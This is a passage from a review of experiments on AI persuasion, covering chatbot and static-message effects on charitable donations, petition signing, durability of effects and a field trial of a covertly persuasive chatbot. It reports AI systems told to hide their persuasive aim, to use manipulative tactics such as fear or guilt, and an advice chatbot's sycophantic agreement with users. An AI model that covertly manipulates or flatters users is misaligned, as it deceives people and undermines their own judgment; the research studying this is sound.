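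Both persuasive formats relied on evidence. Donors often choose charities for emotional reasons, and some researchers have concluded that evidence about how much good each dollar does won't sway them. The preprint *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion* presents the experiment as a test of the opposite view, that sufficiently compelling evidence can redirect donations.

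In White and colleagues' conference abstract, the AI conversation increased donations to the malaria charity by 46.6% compared with the control conversation. The increase was 45.9% in the preprint, which counts three fewer participants. The static message increased donations by 28.7% in both. These figures would normally mean relative increases, so a 10-cent donation would rise to almost 15 cents. If they were percentage points, the AI conversation would have shifted nearly half of every dollar to the charity.

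Converting the increases to cents requires the control group's average donation to the malaria charity, which neither abstract gives. The possible range is still fairly wide:

| Control group's average, if it was | Gain from the static message | Gain from the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 6 cents | 9 cents |
| 40 cents | 11 cents | 18 cents |
| 60 cents | 17 cents | 28 cents |

Nobody could give more than $1, so the control group gave at most about 69 cents on average, and the conversation raised the average by at most about 31 cents.

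Two comparisons don't depend on the missing average. The static message had 63% of the conversation's effect, close to the two-thirds found in the large British experiments on political opinions. People who had the conversation gave about 13% more to the malaria charity than people who read the message (145.9 versus 128.7).

It is less clear whether the conversation reliably beat the message. White and colleagues state that it did, but their abstract gives no interval or p-value for the difference. The preprint's abstract reports that each format differed significantly from the control conversation, but this doesn't show that the two formats differed from each other. With roughly 650 people per group, whether a true difference of 13% would be detectable depends on how much individual donations varied.

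The experiment gives some support to the idea that evidence can redirect donations, since the persuasive material was evidence-based and the effects were large. But no group read a neutral summary of the same facts or received an emotional appeal without evidence. Many participants had probably never compared the two charities, so a few sentences on what a mosquito net costs and how many lives the nets save might have produced much of the gain. Participants who read or heard an argument for one charity before dividing the dollar again also had more reason than the control group to guess what the researchers hoped to see.

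### An AI fundraiser and professional canvassers

In the expert-persuader study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus. After a typed conversation, participants could donate any part of it to Save the Children and keep the rest. The researchers told the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to use impact information, meaning concrete facts about what one person's donation achieves.

In the first version of the paper, the AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence compared with an unrelated chat (interval 11.3 to 23.1), and professional canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence (0.0 to 12.8). The AI raised it by 10.8 pence more than the canvassers did (6.4 to 15.1). In the revised version, the AI raised it by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence.

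Two features of the design make the result more credible. Only 3.5% of participants dropped out after the researchers matched them with a partner, and the rate did not differ detectably between the groups. Everyone also answered questions about their support for Save the Children and their willingness to donate before the conversation. This made the unrelated-chat group think about the charity too, so being reminded that it exists cannot fully explain the AI's effect.

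The AI did better than the canvassers on both parts of the average. The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher, and donors gave 12.9 pence more on average. The second figure needs some caution because the AI's donors include people who would not have given to the canvassers. The AI's effect on people who would have given anyway was larger than 12.9 pence if these additional donors gave only a few pence, as in the invented example, and smaller if they gave the whole £1.

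The canvassers had experience with this charity. Their firm, AppcoUK, raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, or about £36 per donor. But canvassers usually talk to people, and here they had to type. They couldn't paste in prepared text or start writing while they waited for a reply. Persuading a stranger to donate a £1 bonus in a chat is also different from persuading someone to give £36, so the gap between the AI and the canvassers might be smaller on a doorstep.

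It is unclear how much of the AI's success came from impact information. After the conversation, participants rated their partner on 14 statements about seven techniques that might encourage giving. The AI scored 10.3 points higher than the canvassers on impact information. Its lead was larger for helping people plan how they would give (15.0 points) and for building up from small commitments (12.6 points), although the researchers had not told it to do either.

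These ratings may be imprecise measures of what the AI did. It scored higher on all 14 statements, and people found it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. Someone who liked the conversation and had just given money might agree with almost any favourable statement about their partner. To isolate the effect of impact information, researchers would have to give some people the same facts on a page, or tell another version of the AI to leave them out.

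### Six short appeals and a ten-cent bonus

Static AI messages had much smaller effects when researchers compared them with human-written appeals. In experiments by Caffier and colleagues, each participant saw six appeals to donate a ten-cent bonus, all designed to look like posts on the social network X. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the appeals and people wrote the other three.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
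|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 658 | 642 |
| Human writers | 16 people with academic training in behavioural science | 164 members of the public |
| Average per AI appeal | 1.42 cents | 1.33 cents |
| Average per human appeal | 1.27 cents | 1.05 cents |
| Difference | 0.15 cents | 0.28 cents |
| AI appeals' share of all money donated | 52.7% | 55.3% |

The differences are statistically significant in both experiments but amount to a fraction of a cent. The side-by-side format makes them look larger, because someone who moves a cent from a human appeal to an AI appeal widens the gap by two cents.

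Because giving to one appeal leaves less money for the others, Caffier and colleagues also analysed how each donor divided their donations. AI appeals received a larger share than human appeals, by 5.3 percentage points in the first experiment (interval 0.9 to 9.7) and 10.6 in the second (4.5 to 16.7). People gave slightly more to posts near the top of the page in the first experiment, but the order was random and adjusting for it barely changed the result.

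The human writers in the second experiment had a financial incentive, as the ten most successful appeals each earned their author $10. They still did worse against the AI than the academically trained writers had. None of the human writers were professional fundraisers, who might have narrowed or closed the gap.

Length doesn't explain the AI's lead. Its appeals averaged 36 words, compared with 39 for the trained writers and 30 for the public. In both experiments, the AI's appeals used longer words, a more positive tone and more moral language than the human appeals. Any of these differences might have helped, but the researchers did not vary them separately.

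The results on personalisation are mixed. Personalised appeals addressed readers of the participant's own age group, gender, politics and religiosity, generic appeals addressed nobody in particular, and mistargeted appeals deliberately addressed a different kind of reader. In the first experiment, personalised appeals raised no more than generic ones, and mistargeted appeals raised the least. In the second, personalised appeals raised 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic appeals and 11.0% for mistargeted ones.

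Caffier and colleagues think personalisation worked better in the second experiment because its human writers addressed people like themselves. But the AI appeals were the same as before, and the evidence that personalisation helped was, if anything, slightly stronger for them than for the human appeals (p = 0.059 compared with 0.151). A better match between human writers and their readers can't explain the result for the AI appeals. Chance may have affected the results of one or both experiments.

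They also warn that false personalisation can backfire. The evidence for this is weak for donations, because mistargeted and generic appeals raised practically the same amount in the second experiment. Mistargeted AI appeals did clearly worse on persuasiveness ratings and likes. As with empathy in the letters trial, changing what people thought of a message did not reliably change what they did with their money.

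Another fundraising experiment, reported in Niu, Wang and colleagues' *AI helps until you say it does*, found that letters written by AI and letters written by people increased donations by similar amounts. The increase disappeared when readers learned that AI had written or edited the letter. Caffier and colleagues did not tell participants who had written the appeals, so their result may not apply to a charity that labels its AI-written posts.

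### An AI that gives advice

Talking with an AI doesn't always lead potential donors to give more. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery with a £97 prize and asked how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some decided without advice.

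| Group | Average donation (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| AI advice | £25.80 (21.90 to 29.70) |
| Human advice | £28.30 (24.50 to 32.20) |
| No advice | £30.40 (26.20 to 34.50) |

Maier and colleagues detected no differences between the groups. This does not necessarily contradict the Save the Children result, because the two AIs had different tasks. Hackenburg and colleagues told theirs to raise money. Maier and colleagues described the decision to theirs, told it that someone would ask for advice and instructed it to stay on topic. They did not tell it to raise the donation or defend the charity.

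If someone says they plan to give £20, an adviser can simply approve, but a fundraiser has a reason to explain what another £20 would do. The AI affirmed participants' plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged them. Researchers call this habit of agreeing with the user sycophancy.

When Maier and colleagues asked the AI 20 times to make the donation decision itself, with no participant involved, it gave the whole £97 to charity every time. In conversations with participants, it suggested a specific amount 64% of the time. Those suggestions averaged £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 average from human advisers. Talking to participants seems to have shifted the AI's suggestions towards what people already had in mind.

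People also tended to stay with their first idea. Participants who received advice had to state an amount before the conversation, and these first answers accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in their final decisions. The group without advice didn't have to do this, so the comparison between AI advice and no advice includes any effect of committing to a figure early, which could make people less open to change.

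More information did not lead to larger gifts either. The AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with about 65 for human advisers. It was also more likely to share facts about the charity and to give reasons for its suggestions. Participants found its advice much more convincing than human advice (d = 0.91) and said it had changed their minds slightly more. But donations were, if anything, £2.50 lower after AI advice than after human advice, so ratings of a message can be a poor predictor of its effect on behaviour.

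Only 423 of the 572 people in the analysis made a donation decision: 144 with AI advice, 150 with human advice and 129 with none. The rest were advisers. Donations varied widely, with a standard deviation of about £24. With groups of this size, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of around £8 between AI advice and no advice, so it could easily have missed one of £4 or £5.

People with AI advice gave £4.60 less than people without advice. The difference was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval is more informative. The reported test implies a range from about £10 less to £1 more, so the data fit a reduction of up to a third of the usual gift much better than any sizeable increase. Maier and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were 2.4 times as likely if AI advice made no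 difference as under the range of effects they had chosen as the alternative, which is only weak support for no effect. For AI compared with human advice, the figure was 5.2, which is somewhat stronger support.

As a share of the available money, the interval runs from about −11% to +1%. The AI fundraiser's gain was 17% of a £1 bonus in the first version of that study and 21% in the revised one, so sampling error alone is very unlikely to explain the difference between the two experiments. The instructions are an obvious possible explanation, but the experiments also used different models and charities, and their stakes are hard to compare. If one of the 423 people won the lottery, each person's chance at £97 was worth an average of 23 pence, less than the certain £1 in the other study.

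The studies also differed in whether they disclosed the AI. Maier and colleagues told participants they were talking to an AI, while Hackenburg and colleagues did not say whether the partner was a person or a machine. Participants in the advice experiment rated the AI as considerably more trustworthy than human advisers, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Niu and colleagues' result therefore may not mean that people resist an AI once they recognise it. An experiment that randomly told the same model to advise or to persuade, with everything else unchanged, would show how much the instruction matters.

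For now, the advice experiment is better evidence of what happens when people ask an ordinary chatbot about a donation, while the Save the Children experiment is closer to what happens when a charity uses AI to raise money.

### The results side by side

| Study and AI format | Comparison condition | Stake | Effect on donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and colleagues: conversation | Control conversation | $1, split between two charities | +46% in relative terms, cents unknown |
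| White and colleagues: static AI message | Control conversation | $1, split between two charities | +28.7% in relative terms, cents unknown |
| Hackenburg and colleagues: conversation | Unrelated chat | £1 bonus | +17.2 pence (revised version: +21.3) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues: conversation | Professional canvassers | £1 bonus | +10.8 pence (revised version: +14.7) |
| Caffier and colleagues, first experiment: static AI messages | Appeals by trained writers | $0.10, shared among six charities | +0.15 cents per appeal |
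| Caffier and colleagues, second experiment: static AI messages | Appeals by members of the public | $0.10, shared among six charities | +0.28 cents per appeal |
| Maier and colleagues: advice | No advice | £97 lottery prize | −£4.60, not distinguishable from chance |
| Maier and colleagues: advice | Human advice | £97 lottery prize | −£2.50, not distinguishable from chance |

None of these rows compares AI text with neutral factual text. The letters trial comes closest, with its bullet-point report on an invented future. Its 4-point gain in the share of parents who gave could be due to chance.

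## Measuring petition signatures and other political action

Signing a petition costs no money, but it puts a person's name to a cause and gives a campaign group a way to contact them. Researchers can record a signature within a single session, as they can a donation. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used petition signing as the main outcome in two preregistered experiments, with 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults.

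In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned every participant one of eight real petitions. The organisers included the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, the Electoral Reform Society and Compassion in World Farming. Participants rated their support for the petition and its organiser, then chatted by text with an AI for about seven minutes on average. Most talked with a model instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. About a fifth were in a control group that discussed an unrelated, neutral topic such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

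Anyone who then wanted to sign had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organiser and click a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step, which is a much stricter measure than asking people whether they would sign.

| Effect of the AI conversation compared with an unrelated chat | First experiment (8,000 people) | Second experiment (9,950 people) |
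|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Share of the study bonus donated to the organiser | +4.9 points (about 8p) | Not measured |
| Sent charity money to the organiser instead of elsewhere | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised money for the organiser | +2.3 (maximum 100) | Not measured |

The effects on signing are large, and dropout is unlikely to explain them. Only 4.0% of people in the first experiment and 2.9% in the second left after being assigned to a group. Assuming equal dropout rates in the AI and control groups, the effects would still be about 8 and 16 percentage points even if everyone who left the AI group would have refused to sign and everyone who left the control group would have signed.

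The other outcomes show how far the effect spread beyond the act the AI was told to encourage. The bonus ranged from 50p to £4, and people could give any part of it. The gain of 4.9 points is much smaller than the 21-point gain in the later Save the Children experiment, where the AI's task was to raise money. In the first petition experiment, participants could also switch the money they had raised to GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. People who talked with the persuasive AI were 11.3 points more likely to leave it with the petition's organiser.

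The clicking task gives the weakest evidence. Each click raised 3p, so the gain was worth about 7p per person. Part of that gain came from a petition on child poverty, and the effect was no longer statistically significant without it.

It is hard to tell why signing rose more in the second experiment. The researchers replaced two of the petitions with ones on more prominent issues, used some newer models and tried new persuasive strategies. The new strategies can't account for the whole increase, because a prompt used in both experiments, which told the AI to give facts about the issue, raised signing by about 12 points in the first and 16.2 in the second.

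### Eight strategies for getting a signature

In the second experiment, the researchers gave the AI one of eight strategies, with about 1,000 participants for each.

| Strategy | What the AI tried to do | Effect on signing |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Choose freely among the other seven | +23.7 points |
| Implementation intentions | Help people plan when, where and how they would act | +21.2 |
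| Commitment escalation | Move from shared values to small commitments and then a pledge | +20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images | About +19 on average for these four |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | |
| Anticipated regret | Ask people to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | |
| Impact information | Explain what one person's action achieves | |
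| Issue information | Present facts, evidence and expert findings about the issue | +16.2 |

The issue-information strategy was among the best at changing opinions but the weakest at producing signatures. The first experiment had a similar result. Issue information raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200, but the two increased signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 points).

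The other seven strategies in the second experiment raised signing by about 20 points on average, 4 more than issue information did. With groups of this size, the interval for that gap is at most about 1 to 7 points, so the difference is probably real. Issue information still had about four-fifths of the other strategies' average effect, which suggests that facts about an issue help to get signatures but are not the best way to get them.

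The combined strategy's 2.5-point lead over implementation intentions could easily be due to chance. People who talked with the AI using the combined strategy reported nearly all the intended psychological effects, such as regret at the thought of doing nothing, more strongly than usual. Hackenburg and colleagues think the strategy may have worked by combining techniques. The strategies' effects on signing varied much less than their effects on support for the petition, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 SD.

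An AI that uses the issue-information strategy can't stand in for a static factual text, because it is still trying to persuade. Unlike a neutral page about nuclear weapons, it had instructions to get a signature, chose facts that favoured the petition and could answer objections. The result shows which kind of conversation produced more signatures, but not how many people would have signed after reading such a page.

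All eight strategies also told the AI to persuade people to sign. If much of the effect came from people being asked directly, that would help explain why the strategies differed so little. Neither experiment had a group in which the AI mentioned the petition and asked people to sign without trying to persuade them.

### How closely effects on opinion and action are related

Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour, and argue that studies of attitudes may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour. Their first experiment compared 15 conditions, using five AI models with three kinds of persuasive prompt each. Across these conditions, the correlation between effects on support for the petition and effects on signing it was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

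Correlations across fifteen and eight conditions have few data points, even though thousands of people took part. The usual way to approximate a confidence interval is to convert the correlation *r* to *z* = artanh(*r*), add and subtract 1.96/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of conditions, and convert the two limits back.

| | Conditions | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
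| First experiment | 15 | 0.05 | −0.47 to 0.55 |
| Second experiment | 8 | 0.18 | −0.60 to 0.79 |

Both intervals include fairly strong positive and negative correlations, as well as no correlation. Combining the experiments gives a correlation of about 0.09, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.51. This is evidence against a very close match between the two kinds of effect, but a moderate correlation is still quite possible.

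Noise may also have hidden a relationship. The first experiment had roughly 430 people per condition, so each estimated effect on signing could be off by 4 or 5 points. If the true effects of the 15 conditions differed by only 2 or 3 points, noise would account for most of the differences among the estimates and pull any correlation towards zero. This is less of a problem in the second experiment, where the groups were larger and the strategies differed by more than chance would usually produce.

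The correlation shows only whether the AI conditions that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. It doesn't show whether the individuals who changed their minds were the ones who signed, which could be true in every condition even if the averages across conditions were unrelated. A successful attempt to change opinions may still be a sign of an effect on action, since the conversations on average increased both support and signing compared with an unrelated chat.

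Participants' ratings of how much they had learned from the conversation give better evidence that the two effects work differently. In the first experiment, conditions in which people reported learning more had larger effects on support for the petition (r = 0.87) but not on signing (r = −0.15). The same calculation gives intervals of 0.65 to 0.96 for support and −0.61 to 0.39 for signing, which don't overlap. The correlations in the second experiment were almost the same, 0.85 and −0.16, but it had only eight strategies, so the intervals are wide and overlap.

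The researchers had not planned these analyses before the first experiment, but they preregistered them for the second. Participants also reported their own learning, and people may say they learned a lot because a conversation convinced them. Still, the pattern is consistent with the results for the issue-information prompt and with the earlier evidence that information density matters for policy opinions. A static factual text that matched an AI's effect on opinions might therefore still produce fewer signatures, especially if it didn't include a request to sign.

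### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

Political scientists distinguish between persuasion, which changes what people think, and mobilisation, which gets people who already agree to act. This distinction could explain why the AI's effects on opinion and action didn't match. In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the effects on behaviour were concentrated among those who had. They counted people as supporters if they rated their agreement above 5 on a 7-point scale.

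A hypothetical example shows how this can separate the two effects. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people already support a petition and 500 are unconvinced. Without any message, 20% of the supporters sign and none of the others do. One AI's messages focus on getting signatures, which raises signing among supporters to 45% but changes nobody's opinion. Another AI's messages focus on facts, which raises signing among supporters to 40% and moves each unconvinced person's opinion up one point on a seven-point scale, which isn't enough to make them sign.

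| | Rise in average support | Rise in signing |
|---|---|---|
| AI that asks | 0 points out of 7 | 12.5 percentage points |
| AI that gives facts | 0.5 points out of 7 | 10 percentage points |

The factual AI changes opinions more than the other AI but produces fewer signatures, although both mobilise supporters. A researcher who measured only opinion would therefore choose the less effective AI for a petition drive.

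Committed supporters have little room to move up a rating scale, which could create such a pattern artificially. The researchers checked for this and concluded that it didn't explain their result.

If the effect is mainly mobilisation, a fixed message with a link to the petition and a suggestion to sign now may be a more useful comparison than a longer list of facts. Someone who already wants to protect woodland doesn't need to learn why trees matter, but may need to know that a petition exists and that signing takes a minute. Simple text reminders have increased vaccination and the return of screening kits in a similar way. How much a conversation would add to such a message for people who already agree remains untested here.

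### An AI conversation against fixed information cards

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) compared conversations with Google's model Gemini 3 Pro to fixed text, and then asked participants about a petition. Its experiments included 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the public policy part, about 3,600 participants rated a policy, such as allowing police to use live facial recognition in public, from 0 to 100.

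A third of them then turned over six cards with short arguments, chosen to favour one side. The researchers presented these as summaries of opinions from top search results. The others had at least five exchanges with the AI, which argued for one side. In one AI group, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they told it only to persuade people, and not to deceive them.

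Afterwards, participants could say they wanted to sign a petition anonymously and could donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. The petitions and groups were fictitious, but the researchers led participants to believe they were real.

| | Cards | AI with persuasive goal only | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to sign | 33.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% |
| Willing to donate | 12.1% | 14.6% | 14.7% |

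Conversation raised willingness to sign by 6.0 percentage points compared with the cards when the two AI groups were combined (interval 2.7 to 9.3). The manipulative instructions made no detectable difference. For donations, the gain was 2.6 points (simple interval 0.3 to 4.9), but Akbulut and colleagues detected no difference among the three groups after correcting for the number of tests.

The cards were fixed text but one-sided, so they differ from a static factual text as well as from the AI. They were also very short, while the conversations gave people more arguments and a chance to reply. A detailed page might have closed some of the 6-point gap, whereas a balanced page might have done worse than the cards. Subtracting this gap from the 13 to 20 points in the British experiments would not show how much of that effect came from information, because the petitions, models and participants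 differed, and saying yes to an anonymous petition is easier than entering a name and email address on a website.

Changes of opinion seem to have contributed more to the result here. Participants were offered only a petition that matched their final view, and the outcome counted only signatures for the side that the AI or the cards had argued for, so people who ended up on the other side could not add to it. Among those who began on the other side, about 48% changed sides after talking with the AI, compared with 31% after reading the cards.

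About 45% of participants began on the other side, so the AI's higher conversion rate brought over an extra 7% of the whole sample. In the cards group, about half of the people on the favoured side were willing to sign. If converts were equally willing and nobody moved in the opposite direction, the extra converts would account for roughly 3.5 of the 6 points. New converts may be less willing to sign than longstanding supporters, which would lower that share. Even so, effects on opinion and action can be connected when the action depends on which side people take.

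The AI's advantage over cards also varied by subject. In the financial part of the study, 61% of people who talked with the AI risked an extra bonus on the investment plan they had chosen, compared with 52% of those who read cards. In the health part, 10.5% of the AI group and 9.7% of the cards group gave up some of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The health cards looked like reviews by members of a focus group and changed opinions more than the policy or finance cards did. The model's safety training may also have made it less engaging on health, where participants found it more repetitive and less helpful.

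AI can also help write the petition, which people then read as a static AI message. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compares petitions from before and after a platform added an AI writing tool. Fourteen graduate students rated a random sample and judged the later petitions better written and more persuasive on average, but the petitions' outcomes did not improve. Petitions with higher ratings tended to have better outcomes before the tool was added, but afterwards this relationship was weaker or even negative, perhaps because good writing had become a poorer sign of an organiser's effort. The study wasn't randomised, so other changes on the platform could have hidden a benefit.

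### Paid attention, easy acts and the wish to please

Participants in the British petition experiments earned about £12 an hour, which gave them a reason to stay in the conversation that a campaign can't count on. In Kalla's eight-week study of ordinary chatbot use, four in ten people assigned to the slanted chatbot never encountered its message, even though the researchers added features to bring the topic up more often.

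A conversation can be ten times as effective per person as a fixed text and still produce fewer signatures, because more people may read a short message than agree to talk. In an invented example, a campaign contacts 10,000 people. If 100 of them hold a conversation that raises signing by 20 percentage points, the campaign gains 20 signatures. If 2,000 read a fixed text that raises signing by 2 points, it gains 40.

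Signing a petition also takes less commitment than joining a campaign or going to a demonstration. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed earlier randomised experiments on petitions and found that the AI's effects were similar to, and often larger than, those of other methods, including face-to-face canvassing and direct messages. But the earlier experiments varied widely, and the comparison covers only petitions. The researchers leave open whether the AI would also affect more demanding behaviour, such as vaccination or changes in diet.

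Some participants may also have signed because they guessed that the researchers wanted them to, which was easier to guess after a conversation about the petition than after one about recycling. There were 3,171 more responses than people, so many participants took part more than once. The researchers explained the study to everyone at the end, so those who came back may have recognised it.

Politeness probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because signing meant giving a real name and email address to a campaign group. It could still inflate the effect, because people signed during a paid study and can unsubscribe from the emails later.

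In their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues argue that a wish to please researchers can't easily explain effects on attitudes that last for months. That argument doesn't apply to petitions, because a signature is a single act that stays on the petition even if the person signed only to please the researchers.

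## Checking whether effects last and appear outside paid surveys

An effect on donations can be brief, because the charity keeps the money even if the donor loses interest the next day. But vaccination, screening and voting usually happen some time after a person reads a message, so the effect has to last until then. The effect also has to occur among people who aren't paid to read or reply.

### What remained weeks or months later

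The researchers in six studies measured outcomes again after a delay.

| Study and outcome | Compared with | Delay | Returned | Effect at first | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linegar and colleagues: belief in election rumours (0 to 10) | Article or chat on another election topic | 1 to 3 weeks | 81% | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Linegar and colleagues: confidence in the national vote count (0 to 10) | Article or chat on another election topic | 1 to 3 weeks | 81% | +0.16 | +0.08, not distinguishable from chance |
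| Kalla, side experiment: opinion of social media | Balanced chatbot | 3 weeks | 86% | 0.17 SD | 0.10 SD |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025: policy opinions after AI conversation | No persuasive conversation | 1 month | Not given | 100% | 36% to 42% of the first effect |
| Sehgal and colleagues: HPV intention after official text (0 to 100) | No message | 45 days | 69% | +13.5 | +5.9 |
| Sehgal and colleagues: HPV intention after default chatbot | No message | 45 days | 69% | +12.1 | +3.7, not distinguishable from chance |
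| Sehgal and colleagues: HPV intention after conversational chatbot | No message | 45 days | 69% | +8.4 | +3.0, not distinguishable from chance |
| Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn: sustainable choices after whale avatar (0 to 4) | No conversation | 2 months, with a repeat session | 50% | +0.49 | +0.66 |
| Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn: green attitudes after whale avatar (1 to 7) | No conversation | 2 months, with a repeat session | 50% | +0.36 | +0.29, not distinguishable from chance |
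| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: policy opinions after AI conversation (0 to 100) | Unrelated chat | 5 to 10 months | 69% | +12.9 | +1.9 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: policy opinions after human persuaders | Unrelated chat | 5 to 10 months | 69% | +7.3 | +0.4, not distinguishable from chance |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: donation after AI conversation | Professional canvassers | About 4.5 months | Not given | +14.7p | +1.4p, not distinguishable from chance |

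Only the HPV trial compared AI with a static factual text, and the text did at least as well over time. After 45 days, parents who had read the official material still reported intentions 5.9 points higher than parents who got no message (interval 2.1 to 9.7). The default chatbot's effect narrowly missed significance (−0.05 to 7.5), so it may also have lasted. In the direct comparison, intentions were 2.2 points lower with the default chatbot than with the text (−6.1 to 1.8). The text's effect may therefore have lasted equally well or somewhat better, and a chatbot advantage of more than 2 points is unlikely.

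Drop-out makes these figures less certain. At 45 days, 64% of the default chatbot group answered, compared with 70% of the official-text group. Sehgal and colleagues again estimated the missing answers, which works only if the parents who left would have answered like similar parents who stayed. They also gave the maximum intention score to the 82 parents whose child had been vaccinated by then, but leaving those parents out did not change the findings.

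Most of the decline happened in the first 15 days, when the official text's effect fell to 6.1 points and the default chatbot's fell to 3.3. Neither changed much over the next month.

The policy experiments suggest a similar pattern, with effects fading quickly at first and then more slowly. About 40% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after one month. If the effect kept shrinking by 60% each month, an initial 12.9 points would fall to about 0.1 after five months. In the expert-persuader study, 1.9 points remained after 5 to 10 months (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The models and issues differed, but slowing decay fits the two results better than a constant monthly rate of loss.

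AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than the human persuaders at that follow-up (0.5 to 2.4). Uneven drop-out probably doesn't explain this, because people returned at similar rates after AI and human conversations, and the lead remained in Hackenburg and colleagues' checks for selective return. Repeated exposure could have refreshed a fading effect, since participants had about four conversations each on average and some discussed the same issue in more than one experiment. The researchers also hadn't preregistered the follow-up.

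It is unclear whether conversation keeps its lead over fixed text. *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment* describes earlier research on opinion editorials, in which about 50% of the initial effect remained after up to a month. If a conversation moved opinions by 10 points and 40% of that remained a month later, while a fixed message moved them by 7 points and 50% remained, the conversation's lead would fall from 3 points to half a point. This is only an illustration, because the percentages come from different studies.

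To test whether the effect on donations lasted, Hackenburg and colleagues gave returning participants a new £1 bonus and no new appeal. People who had talked with the AI months earlier donated 1.4 pence more on average than those who had talked with canvassers (−2.2 to 5.0). The upper limit of that range is about a third of the original gap between the two groups. The first conversation raised money at the time, but there is no sign that it made people more generous to the charity in the long run.

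The second wave of the election-rumour study took place just after the 2024 election, which itself changed people's opinions. After their candidate won, Republicans' confidence in the national vote count rose by several times the effect of the AI messages, making a small difference between the groups harder to detect. Beliefs about the rumours were more stable, and the reduction in belief after treatment was still detectable (−0.35 to −0.05). That result combines articles and chatbots, and only 501 people from the article side returned, so the study provides little evidence about which format's effect lasted longer.

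The avatar result is the hardest to interpret because it is the only effect in the table that grew. Participants could talk with the same character again between the first session and the follow-up. Because of a software fault, complete records of that repeat session exist for only 142 people. The difference at two months therefore reflects a series of sessions and doesn't show how much of a single conversation's effect lasted.

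Half the sample had also left by then. Those who returned were older, more agreeable and more conscientious than those who didn't. Return rates were similar across the groups, which makes the comparison between them more reliable, but the result may not apply to less conscientious people. The whale was the only avatar with a detectable later effect on product choice, but its lead over the other three combined was uncertain (0.33 choices, −0.01 to 0.66). The text chatbot again had no detectable effect.

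### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

Kalla's field experiment came much closer to everyday use. The researchers built a chatbot service with web search, voice input and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks before the experiment began so they could get used to it and come to trust it.

In August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was to do this at most once per session, and only when the conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or money. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot for eight weeks. People in one of these two groups then each had a single, openly persuasive conversation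 about basic income during the final survey.

The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it relates to many everyday subjects. They also paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, it had reached about a third of the people it was meant to persuade. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the service for all three groups, and the share of people reached rose to 60% by the end.

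The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 SD (interval 0.000 to 0.069), compared with 0.36 SD for the open conversation (0.31 to 0.41). The covert arguments came up rarely, but that explains only part of the tenfold gap. Assignment to the covert chatbot raised the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If the hidden instructions affected only these additional people, the effect on them was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 SD, which is about a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

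Much of the remaining gap may come from how little the covert chatbot said about basic income. It wrote a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered the fewest, but their attitudes didn't move detectably further.

A side experiment suggests that a similar instruction can change opinions when people are already discussing the subject. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to talk with the chatbot about social media. A version that presented social media favourably moved opinions by 0.17 SD compared with a balanced version.

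Participants also rated the covertly persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased than the unmodified one. They were 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but did not use it detectably less during the study.

### What follows for survey experiments

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that persuasive chatbots pose to democracy. Researchers running a survey make sure that the conversation happens and stays on the subject, but in ordinary use people choose what to talk about, and they rarely choose politics. Kalla cites Anthropic's figures on conversations with its chatbot, Claude, for a week in September 2026. Elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations, and requests for advice on how to vote in about 0.01%.

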